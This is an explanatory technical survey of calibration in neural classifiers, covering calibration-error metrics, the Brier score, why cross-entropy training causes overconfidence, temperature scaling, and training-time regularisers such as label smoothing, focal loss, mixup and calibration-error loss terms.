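# Training-time calibration objectives and their robustness to attacks on model confidence

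## What calibration means and how it is measured

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, and most modern classifiers attach a probability to the answer. A classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated, often because their probabilities are too high. One remedy is a training-time calibration objective, which changes the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) so that it increases with excess confidence or with the gap between confidence and accuracy.

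Predicted probabilities matter because people and other programs act on them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) lists screening, triage and pricing among the decisions they drive. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a hospital that accepts a diagnostic network's confident answers and passes uncertain cases to a doctor, and a self-driving car that relies on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure whether the road is clear. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adds the screening of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines, and cites user studies in which people relied more on an AI system when it showed high confidence.

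Any such rule gives someone a reason to tamper with the model's confidence. Lowering it creates a backlog of routine cases for human reviewers, while raising it lets mistakes pass without review. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that prices credit by a model's estimated risk of default. Bad calibration leads the lender either to underestimate its losses or to quote rates that drive customers away. If the lender monitors calibration, an attacker can also worsen the measured calibration to force the model out of service. A confidence attack does this through small changes to the inputs that leave every predicted label unchanged, so a check on accuracy alone would not detect it.

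### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j}},\qquad z=\max_k p_k .$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value, $z$, is its confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. The formula does not guarantee that the prediction has a 0.67 chance of being right. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) calls the outputs pseudo-probabilities for this reason.

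Training usually minimises cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood or log loss. For an input with true class $y$, this loss is $-\log p_y$. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 1.41 if the second is.

### Calibration error

Formally, a model is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=z)=z\quad\text{for every } z .$$

This definition covers only the top prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 metrics, describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of each class to be correct when considered separately, and multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be correct at once. The stricter versions matter when an unlikely outcome would be serious, such as a rare but dangerous disease, but top-prediction calibration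 is the most common form.

No finite sample reveals the left-hand side of the definition directly. Confidence varies continuously, so a given value seldom occurs twice, and a single prediction is simply right or wrong. The usual way round this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares averages within each bin $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

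Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the bin's mean confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70. In the first bin, 51 predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. In the second, 28 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is zero. The ECE is therefore $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$.

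The ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If 34 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 had been correct instead of 28, the ECE with two bins would be $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.15=0.12$. With one wide bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85 and the ECE would be zero, although neither group is calibrated. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. A trained network tends to put most of its predictions in the top few of these bins, which then dominate the total, so some researchers prefer bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. ECE values are hard to compare when their binning schemes aren't reported.

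Gupta and colleagues removed the bins altogether. Their Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error borrows from a classical test of whether two distributions are the same. Sort the predictions by confidence, keep one running total of confidence and another of correct answers, and record the widest gap between them:

$$\mathrm{KS}=\max_{\sigma}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,z_i\le\sigma}(c_i-z_i)\right| ,$$

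where $c_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. In the first example the totals agree after the 40 predictions at 0.70, at 28 each. After all 100 they stand at 79 correct answers against 85 units of confidence, a gap of 6 in 100, or 0.06. That equals the ECE, as it must whenever a model never errs in both directions. In the altered example the early surplus of correct answers offsets the later shortfall, and the KS error is 0.06 where the two-bin ECE was 0.12. So the KS error spares the user the choice of bins, but it can understate the trouble in a model that is underconfident in one range and overconfident in another.

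### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

A model can have no calibration error and still be useless. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of input, one positive 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A model that predicts 50 percent for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish between the two kinds.

The Brier score penalises that kind of emptiness. It comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. His version sums over all the classes and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Ten forecasts of rain in his paper score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had announced 30 percent every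 time would have scored 0.42. For confidence alone the formula is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-c_i)^2 .$$

Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by hedging or exaggerating. The modern name for such a measure is a proper scoring rule. By the definition in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better on average than to state the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score passes by a line of algebra. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected penalty is

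$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$ and nowhere else. Replace the squares with absolute differences and the property disappears. With $q=0.7$, an honest forecast then costs 0.42 on average and a claim of certainty only 0.30, so it pays to exaggerate. Under his own score, Brier wrote, a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

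The same algebra shows why a good Brier score requires both calibration and accuracy. For a group of predictions with confidence $z$ and accuracy $a$, the average score is $(z-a)^2+a(1-a)$. Averaged over groups, the first term is a calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which remains even after every confidence is corrected. It is small when the model separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, or gets nearly all of them right. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended this decomposition to every strictly proper score.

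In the example of 100 predictions, calibration contributes 0.006 to the Brier score and refinement contributes 0.1605, for a total of 0.1665. If all 100 predictions instead had a confidence of 0.79, their overall accuracy, the ECE would drop to zero. The Brier score would fall only to 0.1659, because the model would no longer distinguish the stronger group from the weaker one. A developer who tracked only ECE would see a perfect score and miss this loss.

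When there are many classes, the confidence-only Brier score can be nearly perfect for a model that guesses at random. A model that guesses among 1,000 classes with confidence 0.001 scores about 0.001, because it is almost always wrong and its confidence is almost zero. Brier's original formula gives the same model 0.999. Results in the confidence-only form, which Emde and colleagues use, therefore need to be reported with accuracy.

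### Why cross-entropy training inflates confidence

Cross-entropy is itself strictly proper, so its average over all possible data is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Networks trained on it can still be overconfident because a training set records only one label for each image. A network large enough to fit every label can push the training loss towards zero by giving each label a probability close to one.

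Networks become overconfident as their logits grow during training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proved in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by a constant above one leaves the predicted class unchanged and never lowers the model's confidence in it. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. The loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the prediction is correct, but rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second class is the true one. Late in training, the model classifies almost every training example correctly, so larger logits reduce the total loss. The logits therefore keep growing even when training accuracy no longer improves, since the loss would reach zero only if they were infinite. On new data, the enlarged logits also raise the model's confidence in its wrong predictions.

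In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After the 150th pass, the training loss generally kept falling while the test loss rose, entirely because of images the network misclassified. ECE on the test set rose too. Stopping training early is a poor remedy because it can sacrifice accuracy. Guo and colleagues saw test error on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart, fall from 29 to 27 percent while test cross-entropy was getting worse, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point by ECE made their cross-entropy model considerably less accurate.

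Memorising the training labels may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Lane reports a result by Bai and others that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

Overconfidence is no longer universal. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to lose that calibration when developers fine-tune them with repeated passes over a smaller one. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent image models are underconfident. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, ConvNeXt was underconfident, with 86.2 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but better calibrated, with an ECE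 of 0.038. Penalizing high confidence would make calibration worse in a model like this ConvNeXt, so developers should check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before adding such a penalty.

### Temperature scaling, the standard repair

The most common correction comes after training and leaves the network's weights alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

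$$z_T=\max_k\ \mathrm{softmax}(f/T)_k .$$

A temperature above one lowers confidence and a temperature below one raises it. Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 0 by $T=2$, for example, lowers confidence from 0.87 to 0.67. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. It also works on underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 percent.

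Temperature scaling applies one constant to every prediction, so it reduces confidence in correct predictions along with wrong ones. It can't improve refinement, because it adds no information about which answers to trust. It also relies on future data resembling the held-out set. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the ImageNet images, temperature scaling made another recent model, EVA, less calibrated than it was without scaling, raising its ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity.

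Temperature scaling takes little enough compute to be the baseline for any change to the training loss. Berta and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which new losses improved calibration before this kind of adjustment but not after it. Comparing a calibration objective with plain cross-entropy, without applying temperature scaling to both, can therefore make the objective look better than it is.

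### Two meanings of "bias"

This literature uses the word "bias" in two unrelated senses. The statistical sense is the difference between the average value of an estimate and the truth. Calibration estimates are biased in this sense, most plainly in small samples. If a bin contains a single prediction with confidence 0.7, the measured gap is either 0.3 or 0.7, never zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) use the statistical sense in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, which shows that the bias of their estimator shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

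Obadinma and colleagues write that training-based methods "add bias to help calibrate a model during training". By bias they mean a deliberate pressure on the predictions, usually towards lower confidence, rather than the statistical bias of an estimator. More data removes estimator bias but doesn't determine how strong the pressure should be. The two are connected when the loss contains an estimate of calibration error. The pressure then depends on that estimate, so training works to reduce the estimate's statistical error along with the model's real miscalibration.

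## Choosing a regulariser that discourages overconfident predictions

A confidence regulariser can reduce a model's overconfidence without estimating calibration error. It changes the loss or the labels so that training penalises very confident predictions more. The four best known are label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss and mixup, which researchers applied to overconfidence between 2017 and 2020. All four add little computation and have one main setting for the developer to choose. They push confidence down whether or not the model is overconfident, so a poorly chosen setting can turn an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

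### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on every other class. Label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of that probability to a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes, so the target for class $k$ becomes

$$t_k=\begin{cases}1-\alpha+\alpha/K & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class}\\ \alpha/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With 10 classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the true class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. (Some papers spread $\alpha$ over the wrong classes only, which makes the first figure exactly 0.90.)

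The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, $p_k-t_k$. With an ordinary label this is $p-1$ for the true class, which stays negative however large $p$ becomes, so each training step raises the logit further. With smoothing, the true class's target is 0.91 and the gradient is $p-0.91$, so a prediction of 0.95 produces a positive gradient and the next step lowers the logit. The smoothed loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the targets, which happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)=\ln 91$, or about 4.5, whereas no finite gap minimises plain cross-entropy.

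Szegedy and others introduced label smoothing to improve accuracy. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that it also improves calibration. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.05$ cut the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 2.4 percent, while temperature scaling of the unsmoothed network cut it to 2.1 percent. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reached 2.2 percent and smoothing 3.5 percent, although Müller and colleagues had not tuned $\alpha$ much there. On English-to-German translation, the two methods gave almost the same ECE, and smoothing gave better translations than the unsmoothed model did at any temperature. But the smoothed translation model had a worse cross-entropy on held-out text at every temperature. Since cross-entropy is a proper score, the smoothed model's probabilities were worse overall even though its ECE had improved.

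One drawback of label smoothing is that the network loses information about which classes resemble each other. Every wrong class has the same target, so the network learns to give them all the same logit. Müller and colleagues measured this effect through distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on ordinary labels had an error of 0.67 percent, and its student had an error of 0.74 percent. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59 percent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 percent.

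A best temperature below one on held-out data is the clearest sign that $\alpha$ is too high, because it means that confidence has to be raised. Mukhoti and colleagues found this with a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With plain cross-entropy, the network had an ECE of 15.3 percent and a best temperature of 1.4. With $\alpha=0.05$, the ECE was 15.2 percent and the best temperature 0.7, so smoothing had replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence. Test error fell from 49.8 to 47.1 percent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower ECEs for the same architecture and dataset, with smoothing reducing ECE from 3.7 to 3.2 percent. The networks in that comparison were about 65 percent accurate rather than 50, so the rest of the training recipe probably matters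 as much as $\alpha$.

Label smoothing is still used for language models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies it in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. Ordinary fine-tuning damages calibration, which the paper links to a loss of diversity in the model's internal features. The paper also proves that smoothing acts approximately as a penalty on differences between the logits.

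### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the labels alone and subtracted a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

$$L=-\ln p_y-\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k .$$

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

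The gradient of the entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k(-\ln p_k-H)$. The effect is easiest to see when the wrong classes share their probability equally. Write $p$ for the probability of the true class and $\Delta$ for the gap between its logit and the others. The gradient of the whole loss on the true logit is then

$$-(1-p)\,(1-\beta p\Delta).$$

The factor $-(1-p)$ is the gradient of plain cross-entropy. The second factor shrinks as the gap $\Delta$ grows and changes sign where $p\Delta=1/\beta$, so confidence on a training example settles at that point. With 10 classes and $\beta=0.1$, it settles at a probability of 0.9996, so the penalty barely limits confidence. With $\beta=0.25$ it settles at about 0.90, close to the result of label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$, and with $\beta=1$ it settles at 0.48.

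Pereyra and colleagues chose $\beta$ for task performance, and the best value ranged from 0.1 for CIFAR-10 to 2.5 for translation. On handwritten digits it was 1.0, with a test error of 1.17 percent. By the formula above, a network that fits its training set at that weight gives its predicted digit a probability of only about 0.48, although the prediction is almost always right. That would be severe underconfidence, and the error rate would not reveal it, so a weight tuned for accuracy needs a separate check for calibration. Pereyra and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only when entropy fell below a threshold. Training converged faster, but the threshold was another hyperparameter to choose, and the penalty without it did about as well in most of their experiments.

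The confidence penalty and label smoothing both add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$ to the loss. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Label smoothing adds $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, which grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. The confidence penalty adds $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, which is at most $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

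In later comparisons, the confidence penalty often made calibration worse. Park and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50, it lowered ECE on ImageNet only from 9.1 to 8.6 percent and raised it on Tiny-ImageNet from 3.7 to 4.0 percent. In *Selective Learning*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested it on five image datasets and found a higher ECE than with plain cross-entropy on four of them. On Food101, the penalty raised ECE from 4.8 to 8.1 percent, and label smoothing raised it to 10.5 percent.

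### Focal loss

Focal loss came from object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p ,$$

where $p$ is again the probability of the true class. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives cross-entropy. Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{focal}}}{dp}=-\frac{1}{p}\Bigl[(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p\Bigr].$$

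The slope of cross-entropy is $-1/p$, so the bracket is the factor by which focal loss rescales the cross-entropy gradient. Mukhoti and colleagues call this factor $g(p,\gamma)$. With $\gamma=3$, it is about 1.13 at $p=0.2$, 0.38 at $p=0.5$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$. Focal loss therefore gives an example the network gets badly wrong slightly more influence than cross-entropy does, and gives an example at $p=0.9$ almost none.

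The table below compares how strongly each loss pushes up the true class's logit when there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones are equally likely. A negative number means training lowers the logit.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.25 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
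| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.007 | below 0.0001 |

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty make extreme predictions less confident. Focal loss only reduces the pressure towards higher confidence, and its minimum for a single label is still at $p=1$, although in practice training ends long before predictions reach it. Mukhoti and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer's weights in four ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. The norm was at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated.

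Mukhoti and colleagues also proved a bound that ties focal loss to entropy. For $\gamma\ge1$ and a label distribution $t$,

$$L_{\text{focal}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)+H(t)-\gamma H(p).$$

The proof uses Bernoulli's inequality, $(1-p)^\gamma\ge1-\gamma p$, and the fact that no label probability exceeds 1. Because $H(t)$ is fixed by the data, the right-hand side amounts to the confidence penalty with weight $\gamma$, and lowering focal loss lowers an upper bound on it. With an ordinary label, the proof uses only the true class's part of the entropy, $-p\ln p$, and the bound is loose even when the right-hand side includes only that part. At $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=3$, focal loss is 0.0001, while this reduced right-hand side is $-0.18$. The bound explains why focal loss tends to raise entropy, but the factor $g$ better indicates by how much.

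The developer has to choose $\gamma$. Among values of 1, 2 and 3, Mukhoti and colleagues found 3 the best calibrated, but a larger $\gamma$ isn't always better. At $\gamma=7$ the factor is already about 0.05 at $p=0.5$, so learning stalls while the network is still uncertain. They settled on a schedule with $\gamma=5$ for examples where the network gives the true class a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma=3$ for the rest.

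On CIFAR-100, training a ResNet-50 with focal loss at $\gamma=3$ instead of cross-entropy reduced its ECE from 17.5 to 5.1 percent. Temperature scaling then reduced it to 2.0 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the scaled cross-entropy network, so focal loss improved calibration beyond what scaling alone achieved. On CIFAR-10, both networks had an ECE of 1.4 percent after scaling. On short movie reviews, the same $\gamma$ raised a text classifier's ECE from 7.4 to 16.1 percent. The best temperature was 0.5, which means the classifier had become far too underconfident. Focal loss can also reduce accuracy. In the ImageNet comparison by Park and colleagues, its ECE was about the same as that of temperature scaling, at 1.8 percent against 1.9, but accuracy dropped from 74.0 to 71.8 percent.

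### Mixup

Mixup changes the inputs as well as the labels. It draws two training examples $(x_i,t_i)$ and $(x_j,t_j)$ at random and trains on a blend of them:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde t=\lambda t_i+(1-\lambda)t_j .$$

If $\lambda=0.7$, a picture of a cat overlaid with a fainter dog has a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The gradient is again predicted probability minus target, so the loss on this image is lowest when the cat logit is only $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, above the dog logit. Each blend uses a new $\lambda$ drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, whose $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in label smoothing. Small values of $\alpha$ make most blends almost entirely one image, a value of 1 makes every proportion equally likely, and large values keep the blends near half and half.

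Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup improved calibration on several image datasets and on text, where they blended word representations instead of pixels. To test whether the softened labels mattered, they blended the images but gave each blend the label of the image it was closer to. The calibration benefit did not appear, so it depends on the softened labels.

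ECE was lowest for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose at higher values because the networks became underconfident. Thulasidasan and colleagues also measured overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error kept falling as $\alpha$ rose, even while ECE got worse. A developer who tracks only overconfidence will therefore keep raising mixup's $\alpha$ after calibration has started to worsen. One cause of the underconfidence is that a blended image can be close to a real image of some class while having a different, softened label.

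Combining mixup with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, makes the underconfidence worse because averaging already lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup raised the accuracy of all three but worsened their calibration. Label smoothing also worsened the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially at $\alpha$ of 0.2 or more. Calibration therefore needs to be measured on the ensemble itself, since well-calibrated networks can form a poorly calibrated ensemble.

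Later papers report both benefits and drawbacks of using mixup for calibration. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reports theoretical results in which mixup improves calibration more as models get larger, particularly when they have more parameters than training examples. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) describes a well-studied trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and cites a finding by Wang and others that temperature scaling can make a mixup-trained network less calibrated.

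Mixup has a clear theoretical advantage over temperature scaling in one setting. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) considers networks that fit every training label even though the classes overlap. Such a network predicts with confidence near 1 almost everywhere. Because its confidence hardly varies, a single temperature can only push all its predictions towards random guessing. Mixup prevents the network from reaching that state by training it on blends of examples. According to the paper, blending more than two examples can help further when the labels are very noisy.

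### Why these methods overshoot

Han and colleagues point out that label smoothing, focal loss and the confidence penalty each have one part that raises the probability of the labelled class and another that raises the entropy of the prediction. Mixup has the same effect through its blended labels. None of these losses compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on new data.

Suppose that in a two-class problem, inputs of a certain kind belong to the first class 80 percent of the time, and there is enough data for the network to learn this. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 0.80 for that class. Label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ is lowest at 0.77, the confidence penalty with $\beta=0.25$ at 0.75, and focal loss with $\gamma=3$ at 0.59. These last three losses are not proper scoring rules, so minimising them makes the network less confident than the data warrant.

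Regularisers that discourage overconfident predictions work on many networks because they introduce an error that offsets an existing one. Memorising the training labels inflates confidence, the regulariser lowers it, and at the right strength the result is close to the model's actual accuracy. The amount of inflation varies with the dataset, the architecture and the length of training, so a strength that worked on one problem is only a first guess for the next.

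Another problem is that if a regulariser treats every example the same, making it strong enough to reduce confidence on hard examples that the model has merely memorised also reduces confidence on easy examples that the model gets right. Newer designs try to reduce confidence only where it is unwarranted.

### Selective regularisers

Margin-based label smoothing (MbLS) raises the target of a wrong class only when that class's logit is at least a margin $M$ below the predicted class's logit. With ten classes and $M=6$, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, if the nine wrong classes are equally likely, they all reach the margin at a confidence of about 0.98. If some wrong classes are much less likely than others, those classes reach the margin at a lower confidence, and only their targets rise.

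Park and colleagues object that MbLS never lowers the target of the predicted class, where overconfidence occurs, and relies on the other classes to pull it down through the softmax. Their own method, adaptive and conditional label smoothing (ACLS), adds a direct penalty. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, the terms are

$$\lambda_1\max\bigl(0,\;f_{\hat y}-\min_k f_k-M\bigr)^2\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_2\max\bigl(0,\;f_{\hat y}-f_j-M\bigr)^2\ \text{ for each other class } j .$$

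Both are zero inside the margin, and beyond it their gradients grow in proportion to the excess. Park and colleagues chose $\lambda_1=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=0.01$ by a search on held-out training data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with ACLS had an ECE of 1.0 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for MbLS and 1.9 percent for temperature scaling. The lead of ACLS depends partly on how calibration error is measured. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 1.1 percent with bins of equal width but 2.9 percent with bins holding equal numbers of examples. The penalty can also change the prediction by pushing the top logit below the runner-up, which happened to 0.29 percent of examples in the final training epoch on Tiny-ImageNet.

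Park and colleagues treat a logit gap within the margin $M$ as a sign that a prediction is well calibrated. This is a convention, because the accuracy of predictions with a given gap depends on the dataset. ACLS penalises moderate predictions less than label smoothing does, but $M$ is still a fixed guess, like $\alpha$ in label smoothing.

Dual focal loss addresses the underconfidence of focal loss by looking at a second class. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) replaced the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ with

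$$(1-p+p_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $p_j$ is the largest probability below that of the true class. Take an example at $p=0.5$ with $\gamma=3$. Focal loss multiplies its cross-entropy by 0.125 whatever the other classes look like. The dual version multiplies it by 0.97 if a rival class stands at 0.49, and by 0.17 if nine classes share the remainder equally. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between close competitors and eases off once the true class is well clear. Tao and colleagues prove that this shrinks the range of predictions in which the loss favours underconfidence, though it does not remove it.

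Dual focal loss cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to 1.1 percent, from 4.5 percent with the focal schedule of Mukhoti and colleagues. The best temperature for dual focal loss was 1.0 in all ten combinations of network and dataset, so temperature scaling could not improve its calibration further. Applying temperature scaling to the focal loss networks narrowed the gap and reversed it on two of the four CIFAR-100 networks. On a DenseNet, for example, focal loss with scaling reached 1.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for dual focal loss. All these figures come from a single random seed.

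Dynamic regularisation, which Han and colleagues propose, ranks the examples in each training batch by their current loss. It only pushes the hardest fraction $\eta$ towards the uniform distribution, and it trains the rest with plain cross-entropy. Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 after giving all images from two classes random labels from the other eight, which made about 20 percent of the data unlearnable. ECE was 3.8 percent with dynamic regularisation, 8.4 with label smoothing, 14.2 with cross-entropy and 16.3 with focal loss. The advantage was smaller or absent on data without deliberately added bad labels. On Food101, ECE was 3.7 percent with dynamic regularisation, 1.3 with focal loss and 0.8 with dual focal loss. The method suits a developer who knows that part of the training set is noise and has some idea how much.

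Two further variants do use the model's accuracy. They set the strength of a regulariser from the measured gap between confidence and accuracy, but don't include that gap in the loss. CAMixup, by Wen and colleagues, measures accuracy and confidence for each class on held-out data after every epoch and applies mixup only to classes where accuracy does not exceed confidence. On CIFAR-10 it left mixup off for cars and ships in more than 90 percent of epochs and switched it on for cats and dogs in more than 80 percent. For one type of ensemble, this cut ECE to less than a fifth of its value under ordinary mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. AdaFocal, by Ghosh and others, adjusts the $\gamma$ of focal loss according to whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on held-out data. In a comparison by Tao and colleagues, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of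 1.4 percent with AdaFocal, 8.6 percent with the fixed schedule and 2.9 percent with dual focal loss.

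## Adding a calibration-error term and correcting its bias

AdaFocal and CAMixup use the gap between confidence and accuracy to adjust a regulariser. A calibration term puts the gap itself into the loss. Networks learn from mini-batches, small random groups of training examples, and for each batch of $n$ examples the loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,C,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is usually cross-entropy or focal loss, $C$ is an estimate of calibration error on the batch, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Most such terms can raise confidence as well as lower it, so in principle they suit underconfident networks too.

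The design of $C$ has to address two problems. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. A batch of a hundred or so examples also gives a poor estimate of accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have some calibration error.

### Matching averages over the batch

The simplest term is the difference between confidence and accuracy (DCA), which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*:

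$$\mathrm{DCA}=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\right| ,$$

where $z_i$ is confidence and $c_i$ is correctness (1 or 0), as before. Gradients flow through the confidences but not through the accuracy. The slope with respect to each $z_i$ is $+1/n$ when the batch is overconfident and $-1/n$ when it is underconfident. An overconfident batch therefore puts the same downward pressure on every confidence, including those of correct predictions, and the pressure is as strong for a gap of 0.002 as for one of 0.2.

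DCA compares only mean confidence with mean accuracy, so overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others. Suppose half the predictions have confidence 1.0, the other half have 0.6, and accuracy is 0.8 in both halves. Mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 0.8, so DCA is zero, but the ECE is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.2=0.2$.

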